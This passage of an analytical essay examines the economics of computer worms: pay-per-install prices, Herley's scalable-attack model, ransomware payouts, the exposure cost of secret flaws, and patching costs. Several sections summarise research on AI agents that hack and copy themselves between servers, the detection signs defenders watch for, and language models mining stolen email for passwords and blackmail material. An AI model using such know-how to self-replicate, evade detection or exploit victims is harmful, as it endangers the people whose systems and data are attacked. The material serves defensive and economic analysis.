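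None of these reports gives a dollar figure for the damage, but they suggest that such worms became common within a year. In February, Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) still called software supply-chain worms rare. By October, the technology blogger Trent (2026) described them as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

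### The price of a machine someone else has infected

A criminal who wants infected machines can also buy them. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four services that sold malware installations. The customer supplies a program and a budget, and the service installs the program on as many machines as the budget covers. Many services pay outside hackers a commission for access to the machines. Between August 2010 and February 2011, the researchers imitated the software that these services ran on infected computers and collected more than a million downloads of customers' programs. The downloads included 12 of the 20 most widespread malware families of the time. MIT Technology Review concluded in *Most Malware Tied to ‘Pay-Per-Install’ Market* (2011) that most infected personal computers may have been infected through this market.

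A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, $20 to $160 elsewhere in Europe, and less than $10 in the rest of the world, where the lowest price was $7. The highest price works out to 18 cents a machine. Caballero and colleagues took these prices from sellers' websites, so customers may have paid something different.

At those prices, buying as many infected machines as Slammer reached would have cost between about $500 and $13,500, and buying Code Red's 359,000 would have cost between about $2,500 and $65,000. If either maker spent more than the upper figure, they paid more per machine than a customer would have paid a decade or so later for infected computers in the most expensive countries. A worm that cost $1 million would have to reach about 5.6 million machines to cost less per machine than the highest price, 18 cents, and more than 140 million to beat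 the lowest, and no worm in the first table came close to either number.

The comparison is rough because Slammer infected database servers, which were probably worth more than home computers, and no service could deliver 75,000 machines in 10 minutes. The services also installed several customers' programs on the same computer, so 18 cents bought only shared control of it.

Even so, the market for installations is good evidence that spreading was rarely free for people who wanted infected machines, since nobody would pay for machines they could get from a worm at no cost. A worm's marginal cost can be zero while its average cost, which matters in deciding whether to launch it, is above the market price. The fixed cost also recurs. The sellers' customers altered a typical program about every 11 days to escape antivirus software, and a worm's maker who wanted to keep the infected machines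 would probably have to do similar work.

Worms may still have played a part in this market. Some of the hackers supplying the services already controlled large networks of infected machines, and they may have used self-spreading code to build them. If so, customers were paying for access to machines that someone else's worm had infected. In some countries the price per machine was less than a cent, which is close to what we would expect if each extra machine cost the supplier almost nothing.

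Cheap purchases also make the defenders' disadvantage less dependent on self-replication, because even an attacker who pays for every machine can leave them with a far larger bill than his own. If patching costs $5 per machine, as in the earlier example, the defenders' bill can reach nearly 28 times the attacker's when he buys victims at 18 cents each, and more than 700 times at 0.7 cents.

Later prices are higher, but they come from a different market. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* found that developers paid commercial networks 10 cents to $1.50 for each installation of software such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages. These figures therefore don't show that the price of malware installations rose.

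### Why profitable attackers used other methods

Worms seem to have been a small part of the criminal business by 2010. Caballero and colleagues used a list of 20 malware families from the security company FireEye, and only one of them, Conficker, was labeled a worm. It had a share of about 2.5 percent and wasn't among the 12 families the researchers found in the market. This is a single list from one spring, and the study did not set out to explain a decline in worms, but it does show what customers paid for that a worm would not have given them.

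Buyers of infected machines could choose their victims. A program that sends spam needs little more than an Internet address, and the researchers saw one such program distributed worldwide. Sellers of fake antivirus software concentrated on Europe and the United States because they needed people who spoke a particular language and could pay by particular methods. These preferences, along with differences in supply, explain the more than tenfold gap in price between countries. A worm that probes at random infects any vulnerable machine it finds. CAIDA (2001), the research center that tracked the Code Red outbreak, placed 43 percent of the infected machines in the United States, so more than half were elsewhere.

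Caballero and colleagues suggest that buyers could also add machines when it suited them, which kept the infections fairly quiet, whereas a campaign that depends on tricking people into spreading the malware needs more careful design and timing. If the authorities dismantled a criminal's network, he could rebuild it for a modest payment. He didn't need to know how to break into computers, because specialists in the market did that part of the work.

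This evidence is about what buyers wanted. It can't rule out other causes, such as better firewalls or automatic updates, which the study did not test.

The package worms fit this explanation. Almost every machine that installs an npm package belongs to a programmer or is a server working for one, and these machines often hold keys to other systems. SANDWORM_MODE, the worm of February 2026, sent cryptocurrency keys to its operators within seconds of installation. A worm that spreads through npm can therefore reach valuable victims without anyone having to select them. That may be why self-spreading attacks returned there first, though the reports on them don't test the idea.

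### What the damage figures can prove

A skeptic might accept these numbers and still doubt that worms favor the attacker. People use networked computers for far more than they did in 2001, which they presumably wouldn't do if attackers had gained a lasting advantage. Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* makes a broader argument of this kind, in response to the fear that an AI could invent technologies that let it defeat humanity. Part of his evidence is that the share of people killed in wars shows no clear long-run trend over centuries of new weapons. One reason for this stability is that an attacker who invents a powerful weapon may soon have to defend against copies of it.

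*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a published reply, welcomes the attempt to use data but objects that deaths in war do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance usually describes two opponents fighting over something in particular, rather than the whole world. Theorists expect more wars when attack is easier but longer wars when defense is easier, and long wars can be very deadly, as the First World War was. The death rate can therefore stay steady even when the balance changes a lot. The reply suggests looking at how much territory changes hands instead.

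The same objection applies to damage from worms, whether the damage is low or high. Slammer did less harm than it could have because its maker included nothing destructive, which is unrelated to the cost of stopping it. A decade with little damage might mean that attackers were weak, that they preferred to buy access to their victims, or that defenders were spending heavily. In the last case, attackers would have a large advantage despite the low damage. High damage can also be misleading. Much of the harm WannaCry did may have been cheap to prevent, since a patch already existed when it struck.

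According to the reply, a temporary advantage can be enough if the attacker does permanent harm while it lasts. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. The reply also notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600 even without a trend in the average, and argues that the maximum matters more to anyone worried about the worst case. One reader answered that the early wars may have been just as destructive for the countries involved, and that later wars simply drew in more of the world at once. That would be little reassurance about software, given Schneier's class breaks.

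## Can the attacker gain from every machine the worm reaches?

WannaCry's makers gained from very few of the machines the worm reached. It encrypted the files on each computer, and the attackers demanded $300 to $600 in bitcoin for the key. Davis reported in *WannaCry hackers cash out $143,000 in ransom money* that the worm infected over 300,000 computers and that 338 victims paid, or about one for every 900 machines. The payments were worth $143,000 when the attackers withdrew them in August 2017, or around $140,000 according to Meyer (2017) in *WannaCry Ransoms Suddenly Leave Attackers’ Bitcoin Wallets*.

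The average machine therefore brought in about 48 cents. At that rate, the $1 million worm from the earlier examples would have to reach about 2.1 million machines to pay for itself. Self-replication removes the cost of reaching a machine, but not the separate cost of profiting from it.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, divides attacks by how their costs grow. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, writes the attacker's reward as

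R(N) = N·Y·V

where N is the number of users attacked, Y is the share of them who fall victim, and V is the average amount the attacker extracts from each victim. Profit is R(N) − C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. Doubling N doubles the reward from any attack. It also doubles the cost of a non-scalable attack, which takes effort on each user, so that C(2N) = 2·C(N). In a scalable attack, C(2N) is less than 2·C(N).

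That inequality, read literally, covers almost any attack with a fixed cost, even one that takes $100 of work on each machine. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley tightens the definition: an attack is scalable only if doubling the number of users attacked adds very little to the cost. He counts phishing, viruses and worms as scalable, but thinks most types of attack are not, because they take effort on each target.

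His main example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Suppose the sender only broke even, so the campaign also cost $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each person at minimum wage could reach 386 people for the same money. To earn as much as the spammer, this attacker would have to make about 900,000 times as much from each person, by succeeding more often, choosing richer victims, or both.

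In a phishing experiment that Herley cites, personalizing the messages raised the success rate from 16 to 72 percent, only a 4.5-fold gain. He allows that a skilled attacker might close the gap through success rate alone, because spam succeeds so rarely. But he thinks this is a poor plan because mass attacks drive down the price of whatever they steal, such as passwords, while the targeted attacker still has to spend an hour on each victim.

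Herley concludes that putting effort into individual targets makes sense only when they are worth much more than average. Such people must exist, and the attacker must be able to identify them. Herley says fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth. That figure looks low, but Herley's argument requires only that valuable targets be a small minority. Everyone else is safe from this kind of attacker, even with poor security, because attacking them would waste his time.

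A worm's maker is a scalable attacker up to the point of infection. If he then has to work on each machine by hand, he has the costs of a targeted attacker.

### One measured conversion rate

The figures for the spam campaign come from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), which measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers used Storm, a network of infected computers. Its operators used it to send spam and expanded it by persuading people to download its software. Storm passed its instructions through intermediate machines, so the researchers ran eight of these and changed the links in some of the spam passing through. Anyone who clicked one of these links arrived at a harmless copy of the spammer's website on the researchers' server.

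Out of about 348 million emails advertising an online pharmacy, 28 led someone to the purchase page, or about one in 12.4 million. Kanich and colleagues counted these as attempts to buy rather than completed sales because their copy of the site collected no card details. They also altered about 120 million emails designed to spread Storm itself, so that the emails delivered a harmless stand-in for its software. 541 machines ran the stand-in, or roughly one for every 225,000 emails. An email designed to spread Storm was thus about 55 times as likely to gain a machine as a pharmacy email was to produce an attempted purchase.

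Selling to so few people could still be profitable, but probably only because Storm used other people's computers. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that the retail price of spam delivery was just under $80 per million messages. At that price, sending the pharmacy emails would have cost almost $28,000, ten times what they earned. The researchers estimated that Storm's whole pharmacy business brought in about $7,000 a day, as InternetNews reported in *Spam Not So Profitable?*. They called this a rough extrapolation from their sample.

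### What it costs to turn a machine into money

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that an attack's cost can never be exactly zero, because criminals would then attack every target continuously. This argument fits spam better than worms, since Slammer's copies did probe the Internet continuously. He argues more convincingly that the full cost of an attack includes finding profitable victims and getting the money out.

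Finding them is hard when they are rare. Suppose one person in 100 is worth attacking, and some visible sign picks out such people correctly 90 percent of the time. If only one person in 100,000 were worth attacking, the same sign would be right less than 1 percent of the time, because the false alarms would swamp the real finds. (Herley gives 0.09 percent, but this comes from an approximation that fails at such high accuracy. Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9 percent.)

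A worm's maker can infect every machine he reaches, then choose his victims after seeing what each machine contains. Even if he has time to exploit only a hundred, extra machines can be useful because he can pick the best hundred from a larger pool. If a quarter as many machines are worth $2,000 as are worth $1,000, and the number falls by the same ratio each time the value doubles, then infecting 100 times as many machines makes the hundredth-best one worth ten times as much. But a person or program has to examine all the machines to find the best ones.

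Moving stolen money can limit the attacker even more. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, people who accept a stolen transfer and send the money on in a form that no bank can reverse. Herley reports that each mule can be used only once or twice before transactions start to bounce. A thief with a million bank passwords and 100 mules could empty about 200 accounts. The other 999,800 passwords would earn him nothing unless he recruited more mules or sold the passwords. Herley cites anecdotal accounts of sellers asking fractions of a penny on the dollar.

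Ransomware avoids the need for mules because victims send the money themselves, usually in bitcoin payments that nobody can reverse. But WannaCry gave many victims the same few bitcoin addresses, so its operators couldn't tell who had paid. Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues explain in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* that operators in this position can ask each victim for proof of payment, but others can copy the proof because bitcoin transactions are public. WannaCry's operators left the files encrypted, so a victim who heard about this had little reason to pay.

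Better software solves the payment-matching problem once for all victims. Two other ransomware families, Locky and Cerber, created a separate payment address for each victim, so they could match payments automatically. According to UC San Diego, Cerber took in roughly $200,000 a month, which is more than WannaCry earned in total. Huang and colleagues traced at least $16 million from 19,750 likely victims of ten ransomware families over two years, or about $810 each. WannaCry's low income is therefore weak evidence about what a well-designed worm could earn.

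Bargaining is harder to turn into a fixed cost. WannaCry's ransom did not depend on who owned the machine, which saved the attackers work but probably lost them money, since a hospital can pay far more than a student. To charge the hospital more, someone has to identify it, judge how much it can pay and answer its messages. Software could do some of this by 2017, when Spora, another ransomware family, based its demands partly on the estimated value of each victim's files.

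The attackers also have to convert the bitcoin into ordinary money. *WannaCry Ransomware*, from the British security institute RUSI, points out that anyone can follow transfers between bitcoin addresses. The ransom money stayed untouched for 12 weeks, and Quartz wrote that few people expected it ever to move because police forces were surely watching. Other operators used services that mix many people's bitcoin, or cashed out through an exchange that US authorities later seized. The difficulty of cashing out depends more on the size and fame of the haul than on the number of victims, so moving the money from 3,380 payments need not take ten times as much work as moving it from 338.

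### Profit, espionage and destruction

These costs apply mainly to attackers who want money. Herley notes that many other attackers succeed as soon as they gain access. Someone who wants to deface a website, for example, doesn't need to find a buyer.

A spy needs the right machines and someone to make sense of what they contain, even though he has no ransom to collect. Most computers hold nothing of interest to him, and the useful ones produce more material than a small staff can read. The Enron email collection, which investigators released after the energy company's collapse, contains about half a million messages from 150 employees. A person reading one a minute, full time, would need about four years to finish. An extra infected machine may therefore cost the spy nothing to reach but be useless to him until an analyst has time for it.

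Destruction requires none of this work, because a worm that erases files doesn't need the victim to reply or anyone to read the files first. NotPetya was probably such a worm. It resembled ransomware, but Tom's Hardware's *WannaCry Attackers Empty Their Bitcoin Wallets With Roughly $145,000 Inside* notes that it seemed more focused on destroying data than on holding it for ransom. WannaCry earned about $143,000 while costing a single health service an estimated £92 million. A thief gains only the ransom, but an attacker who wants to cause harm gains from the damage, which grows with every machine without further work by the attacker. The argument from zero marginal cost is therefore strongest for destructive attacks.

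Even a destructive attacker may care whom he hits. WannaCry forced emergency rooms in Britain to turn away patients, and Quartz reports that it also shut down a Spanish telecommunications company and a Russian mobile operator. Suppose a government spends $1 million to build a worm that does $20 of damage to each of 8 million machines, and 5 percent of those machines belong to its own citizens or allies. The worm then does $8 million of damage to the government's own side, which is $1 for every machine it reaches and eight times what it cost to build.

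Retaliation can depend more on which machines a worm infects than on how many. A million infected home computers might provoke only a police investigation, while one infected hospital or power company could bring a military response. The maker of an indiscriminate worm can't tell in advance which machine will provoke severe retaliation, so each extra machine adds a small chance of a very large loss.

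The maker can try to program the worm to spare certain countries or organizations. This adds to the fixed cost, and the worm may misidentify machines. It also slows the spread, because a spared machine, like a patched one, does not pass the worm on. An attacker with no allies, no computers of his own to protect and no fear of punishment avoids these losses, but few governments are probably in that position.

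### Does AI remove the work on each victim?

Language models can read files, look at photographs and write messages, which is much of the work that used to limit attackers to a few victims. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the same trade-off between reach and precision as Guan and colleagues, and also expect AI to remove it. They use a simple formula for the value of an attack:

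value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

The formula has no separate term for work on each victim, so the cost of that work reduces the profit per exploit. AI could raise that profit by finding something more valuable than a standard ransom, or by doing the same work for less. It could also lower the fixed cost in the last term.

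Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on the Enron emails. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600 with more than 95 percent accuracy. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. One employee discussed groceries in one set of messages and secret meetings in another, and the model worked out that the employee was having an affair with a coworker. A blackmailer could use this, and a keyword search would not have found it. The emails have been public for more than two decades, though, so the model's training data may have included discussion of them.

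The costs vary enormously with the task:

| What the model looked for | AI cost | What it found | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords in the Enron emails | $60 to $100 | Over 600 | 10 to 17 cents |
| Personal relationships in the Enron emails | Several thousand dollars | One affair | Several thousand dollars |
| Financial documents among 1 million web images | About $10,000 | 12 | About $830 |
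| Incriminating talk in 680 Enron recordings | Up to $15 | 3 cases | Up to $5 |
| Serious flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions | $270 | 3 | $90 |

The last column leaves out human labor. People had to check 210 images that the model had flagged to find the 12 real ones. The researchers also tested 54 reported extension flaws by hand, and only 19 were real, including the three serious ones. Carlini and colleagues say that some of these attacks, including the one on browser extensions, were still too expensive to be worthwhile. They expected prices to keep falling, and reported that a small model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

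The password search cost 40 to 67 cents for each of the 150 employees, about what WannaCry earned per machine. The search that uncovered the affair cost perhaps $20 or $30 per employee. Both searches are still non-scalable by Herley's definition, because reading twice as many people's email costs twice as much. AI has made the work on each victim much cheaper, but the attacker's total cost still rises in proportion to the number of victims unless the victims' own machines can run the model.

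An attacker can reserve the expensive model for the machines that look most profitable. Suppose a worm has copied 1 million mailboxes like the Enron ones. Running the conventional tool on all of them would cost about 1 cent each, or $10,000. Running a $25 search on the most promising 1 percent would cost another $250,000, for an average of 26 cents a mailbox. However, the conventional tool can recognize a card number but not evidence of an affair, so the attacker may miss the most profitable victims.

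The tests went less far toward collecting money. In one, a model working through a victim's browser session filled in the forms for a $500 transfer on a real bank's website, using about $3 of computing. The bank would have stopped a real theft by asking the customer to confirm a transfer to a new recipient. A thief who got past that check would still need somewhere to send the money, and a language model doesn't ease the shortage of money mules. Carlini and colleagues didn't test whether a model could negotiate a ransom or persuade a blackmail victim to pay.

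Later figures mostly concern the fixed cost. *Failure got cheap*, a 2026 personal blog post by lucavauda, applies the same formula to newer models and cites a search of about 1,000 runs that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system for under $20,000. The post argues that the number of attempts attackers can afford, rather than the choice of target, will now limit them. That may be right about breaking in, but the post gives no figures for what an attacker earns from each victim afterward.

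Espionage may change more than crime, because most of the work is reading and the spy doesn't have to collect payment from anyone. Having a model read the emails for several thousand dollars costs far less than paying an analyst to spend four years on them. The model will miss some things and make up others, but a spy can tolerate many errors if the goal is only to find the ten mailboxes that a person should read.

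Herley's point about falling prices also applies to criminals who use AI. If one group can cheaply search a million machines for secrets, others can do the same, and their worms may reach many of the same machines. If five blackmailers already have someone's private photographs, that person gains little by paying one of them.

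## Does the risk of detection put a price on each extra target?

An attacker who could profit from every machine might still not want to infect them all, because any one infection could lead to the attack's discovery. Every copy of an ordinary worm uses the same flaw. If one victim notices something odd and sends a copy to a security company, researchers can identify the flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and the attacker may lose access everywhere. The exposure cost comes from this risk.

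### The expected loss from one more host

Suppose each infected host exposes the attack with probability q, independently of the others, and secrecy is worth V to the attacker. The nth host can cause a loss only if the n − 1 hosts before it have not already exposed the attack, and the chance of that is (1−q)^(n−1). The nth host therefore adds an expected loss of

V·q·(1−q)^(n−1)

With V at $1 million and q at one in 1,000, the losses are:

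| Host | Expected loss it adds | Total expected loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000th | About $370 | $632,000 |
| 5,000th | About $7 | $993,000 |
| 10,000th | About 5 cents | Just under $1 million |

The expected loss from exposure across N hosts is V·(1−(1−q)^N). It can't exceed V, because the attacker can lose the secret only once. In an attack on a few hundred machines, the risk of exposure works much like a price of up to $1,000 per target. For a worm that reaches 10 million machines, the loss is $1 million in total, or 10 cents a machine, and is effectively part of the fixed cost.

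The falling figures apply to someone who releases a worm and can't call it back. A spy who picks targets one at a time, and knows nobody has noticed him so far, faces the full $1,000 at every new target.

Exposure cost can therefore push attackers toward very small or very large attacks. If each machine is worth $100 to the attacker, infecting 500 brings in $50,000 but carries an expected loss of about $394,000 from exposure. Infecting 100,000 brings in $10 million, and the loss from exposure is at most $1 million. This assumes that the worm keeps spreading after it is discovered. If discovery stops it at once, the attacker will reach only 1/q hosts on average, or 1,000 in this example, however many are vulnerable.

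The exposure cost is zero when V is zero, as it may be for an attacker who wants visible damage. An attacker who uses a publicly known flaw has little to hide, and one whose secret is already out has nothing more to lose. A panelist quoted in Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* says that when a cheap exploit becomes available, ransomware groups all use it immediately and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks.

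### What an undisclosed flaw is worth

Brokers publish the prices they offer for undisclosed flaws, which give a rough idea of V. The security company TrendAI collected several price lists in early 2026 for TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. These offers come from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that resells to institutional clients:

| What the flaw or set of flaws breaks into | Offer | Exposure cost of the first host if q is 1 in 1,000 |
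|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million | $5,000 to $7,000 |
| Windows computer, with no action by its owner | $1 million | $1,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 | $100 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 | $50 |

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) classes such price lists as offers only, because they don't show that anyone sold at those prices. It treats as more credible the $900,000 reported for Azimuth's work to get the FBI into a dead gunman's iPhone in the San Bernardino case.

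Even a confirmed price is an imperfect measure of V. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price, only a value to a particular buyer, and he subtracts the cost of exposure from that value. An attacker who can buy a replacement may lose roughly the price of that replacement, plus whatever the current operation would still have brought in.

Part of the price is for secrecy. TrendAI also runs a program that buys flaws so that software makers can fix them, and its contests paid $3,000 to $25,000 for an attack on a home router, compared with Crowdfense's offer of $50,000. For phones, TrendAI says brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much. Contest prizes and brokers' offers aren't quite the same thing, but TrendAI attributes the brokers' premium to the flaw staying secret and usable as a weapon.

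Criminal markets show a similar gap. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports, citing the Russian security company Bi.Zone, that exploits for known flaws in web applications cost $500 to $10,000, while exploits for undisclosed flaws in corporate equipment start at $50,000 and can exceed $100,000. Secrecy explains only part of this gap, because the exploits also target different kinds of products. The price of an exploit for a known flaw doesn't measure V, because the buyer is paying for a working program.

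If the risk of exposing a flaw makes attackers limit their targets, we should expect them to use cheap flaws more freely. TrendAI calls flaws in network equipment "affordable enough to burn" and says that some campaigns used a single flaw against hundreds of victims worldwide.

AI may make exposed flaws cheaper to replace. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW combined three flaws into a working attack on the Chrome browser in six days. If an attacker could replace a lost secret for $250,000, the exposure cost of the first host in the $1 million example would be $250. But CNews reported in August 2026 that prices on criminal markets had remained steady and AI tools still couldn't produce a finished, working exploit. Both reports could be right, since XBOW's researchers are specialists and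 most buyers are not.

### Do attackers hold back?

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model an attacker who has a secret way into a rival's systems and decides each year whether to use it. He knows what is at stake this year, but not what will be at stake later. Stealth, S, is the probability that the method will still work next year if he uses it now. Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work if he doesn't. Using it therefore costs him

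w·(P−S)·V

where V is the value of still having the method next year and w discounts future gains. In one of their examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. The method is then worth 5.77, so using it costs about 2.1, and the attacker should wait for a year when the stakes are at least 3.

An attacker has less reason to save a method that is unlikely to stay secret even if unused. In another example, where using the method halves its chance of lasting, an attacker should use it at once for even the lowest stakes if its Persistence is 0.1, but wait for stakes of 4 if its Persistence is 1. Axelrod and Iliev also find that waiting makes no sense when the stakes never change, as with a criminal who steals card numbers.

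Persistence seemed high when they wrote, as they cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that AI has changed this. She defines a "half-day" as a still-secret flaw in software that AI models search so heavily that the flaw probably won't stay secret for long. If she is right, attackers have more reason to use their flaws quickly and widely. But she doesn't measure how much sooner flaws now become known, and CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) suggests that many still stay secret. Bi.Zone checked the flaws that criminals advertised between January and October 2026. Where a match was possible, 77 percent still had no public description by November. Some of these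 may never have existed, since sellers can advertise flaws they don't have.

The best data on how widely attackers use secret flaws are old. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that appeared before the flaws they used became public. They found 18 such flaws, and the attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Fifteen of the flaws turned up on fewer than 1,000 of the computers, while attacks using the other three affected thousands or even millions of people. This split is consistent with a risk of detection that favors either very small or very large attacks, but an attacker with few worthwhile targets would also infect few machines, even with no fear of detection.

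After disclosure, attacks using these flaws increased by up to 100,000 times. By then, the original attackers no longer risked revealing a flaw by using it, but every other attacker had also learned of it, and the data can't show how much each change contributed.

Bilge and Dumitras also say that the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection. A worm would have even odds of staying hidden on that many machines if q were about one in 530,000. But the example is doubtful because Microsoft patched the flaw in October 2008, the month before Conficker appeared.

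Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 90 secret flaws in active use in 2025. They firmly attributed the first use of 15 to commercial spyware companies, 12 to governments and nine to criminals. Spies and spyware customers usually choose their targets, so they can limit their exposure, unlike the maker of an indiscriminate worm.

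### Three discoveries

Each infected machine that didn't help Stuxnet reach the enrichment plant increased the risk of detection without benefiting the worm's makers. According to Axelrod and Iliev, the worm went undetected for 17 months, but its code escaped from the plant, probably to its makers' surprise. Researchers found it in 2010, after it had spread well beyond its target.

The discovery exposed four secret flaws at once. Replacing them would have cost up to $2 million, based on the top price of $500,000 each that Bilge and Dumitras give for that period. By then the worm had disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, so its makers lost less than they would have if it had been discovered at the start. Axelrod and Iliev think the makers may have given too little weight to the precedent the worm set for industrial sabotage by computer. They also mention a benefit, since the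 discovery alerted American companies to weaknesses in their own control systems.

The makers didn't fully control the secret either. Bilge and Dumitras report that other malware had used one of the four flaws for more than two years before the flaw was disclosed, so each group could have exposed it for both.

Detection helped limit WannaCry's spread, although exposure at first seemed unlikely to matter. The worm exploited a flaw that was already public, and its ransom demand revealed it to every victim. But each copy also tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. On the day of the outbreak, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins found the address in a captured copy and registered it for about $10. Copies that could reach the address then stopped spreading.

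Discovery ended the WannaCry attack early, so its makers lost what the rest of it would have earned. If the worm would otherwise have infected another million machines and earned the same 48 cents from each, they lost $480,000. V can therefore be substantial even without a secret flaw, if every copy shares a weakness that defenders can use. Not every worm has such a weakness, and later versions of WannaCry lacked the kill switch.

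Researchers can catch package worms quickly because they can inspect a package as soon as it appears in a public registry, without waiting for a victim to complain. They caught the Tensorlake release after about 11 minutes. An extra download therefore adds little to the risk of detection, but each new package the worm publishes gives researchers another chance to notice it. Detection isn't always so fast. The testmetest worm went about three months before researchers described it.

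Discovery also didn't end the wider series of attacks. Anyone could copy the code of the May 2026 worm from GitHub, so later attackers had less to lose from being caught. They still lost the infected packages and any stolen keys that the owners replaced.

### Attacks written afresh for each target

Defenders learn less from capturing one copy of a worm that devises a separate attack for each machine. Guan and colleagues point out that patching one flaw closes only one of the routes their AI worm can try. Suppose a worm relies equally on 20 secret flaws, together worth $1 million, and each exposure reveals one. If the chance of exposure per host, q, is 1 in 1,000, the first host's exposure cost is $50, compared with $1,000 if exposure revealed all 20 flaws. Guan and colleagues' worm mostly used publicly known weaknesses, so exposure would reveal few secret flaws.

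The copies still share some features, including the software that directs the AI model, and defenders can look for behavior instead of a particular flaw. Guan and colleagues list three signs that their worm consistently produced: regular messages to its controllers over unusual network ports, automatic installation of new login keys, and reuse of the same stolen credentials on many machines. They caution that they didn't design the prototype to hide, and that a real attacker could try to conceal these signs.

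In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested AI agents that copied a model from server to server. They list large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, new model-serving programs and network scanning as signs of such an attack. One of their models takes up about 119 gigabytes, while the Slammer worm fitted in a single 404-byte packet. But large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, so they may not arouse suspicion there.

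An attacker may therefore lose less when defenders find a copy of an AI worm, but the worm may be easier to find. If the loss V fell to $50,000 while the chance of detection q rose to one in 50, the first host would again cost the attacker an expected $1,000. Nobody has measured q for such a worm, because neither experiment included the monitoring that a company would normally have.

Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes needed for each copy with the median detection time of 10 days in the security company Mandiant's 2024 report. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a newer median of 14 days for 2025, and 122 days for espionage. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, so a typical company might notice it only after it had spread widely.

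These medians measure how long one organization takes to learn of one break-in, but a worm's maker has to worry about whichever victim notices first. If 100 organizations are infected at once, and each is equally likely to detect the worm on any given day, a median of 14 days for each implies a median of a little over three hours for the first. That first detection helps the other 99 only if they hear about it. Golden Gate Institute makes the same point about spam, where an attacker can safely keep adding organizations as long as those organizations don't share what they detect.

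## Do defenders of computers have to pay for every machine?

In the worm examples so far, defenders pay $5 to install a patch on each machine. This figure is invented, and it accounts for almost all of their costs. Real patching has several steps, and some of them cost the same for a thousand machines as for a billion.

### The life of a patch

A software company has to find a flaw, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) cites anecdotal evidence that one such cycle can cost up to $1 million for critical software such as a large company's databases. The company pays this once, and sending the patch over the Internet adds very little per copy.

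The recurring costs begin when the patch arrives. An organization may test it against its own programs, choose a time to install it, restart the machines and repair any that fail. It pays for testing only once per patch, so testing costs a bank with 50,000 computers much less per machine than it costs a dentist with five, but restarts interrupt everyone. Anderson and colleagues report that each time Google patched the core of the operating system on its employees' workstations, the restarts cost more than $1 million in lost work. One company's restarts could therefore cost as much as writing an expensive patch for all its users worldwide.

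Their other estimates, listed below for the whole world in a year around 2010, show how much of the spending on defense repeats. The last column sorts them by what makes each cost grow.

| Cost | Estimate | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing patches | $1 billion | Each new flaw |
| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion | Sold per machine, but written once |
| Companies' general defenses | $10 billion | Each organization, and partly each machine |
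| Users cleaning infected machines | $10 billion | Each infection |
| Police work | $400 million | Each investigation |

The $1 billion for patches is only an illustration, and it leaves out installation. The $10 billion for cleaning is also weak, because Anderson and colleagues scaled it up from a cautious guess about Britain, which they based on an American consumer survey they didn't trust. They have a better figure from Germany, where a national center spent about €2 million in its first year telling 315,518 people that their computers were infected. That is roughly €6 a person, including setup. Most of those people ran an automatic cleaning tool, and fewer than 1 percent needed help by phone. Anderson and colleagues expected each additional user to cost less.

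An owner who buys antivirus software pays for each machine, but protecting one more machine costs defenders as a group far less than the price of a license. Anderson and colleagues value a household license at $10, most of which covers a share of the cost of writing and updating the program. Some companies give households the program free and recover that cost from business customers.

### What automatic updates changed

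Phones, web browsers and home versions of Windows now install most patches automatically. The owner loses some bandwidth and may have an overnight restart. Installing a patch on one of these machines probably costs much closer to 5 cents than to $5.

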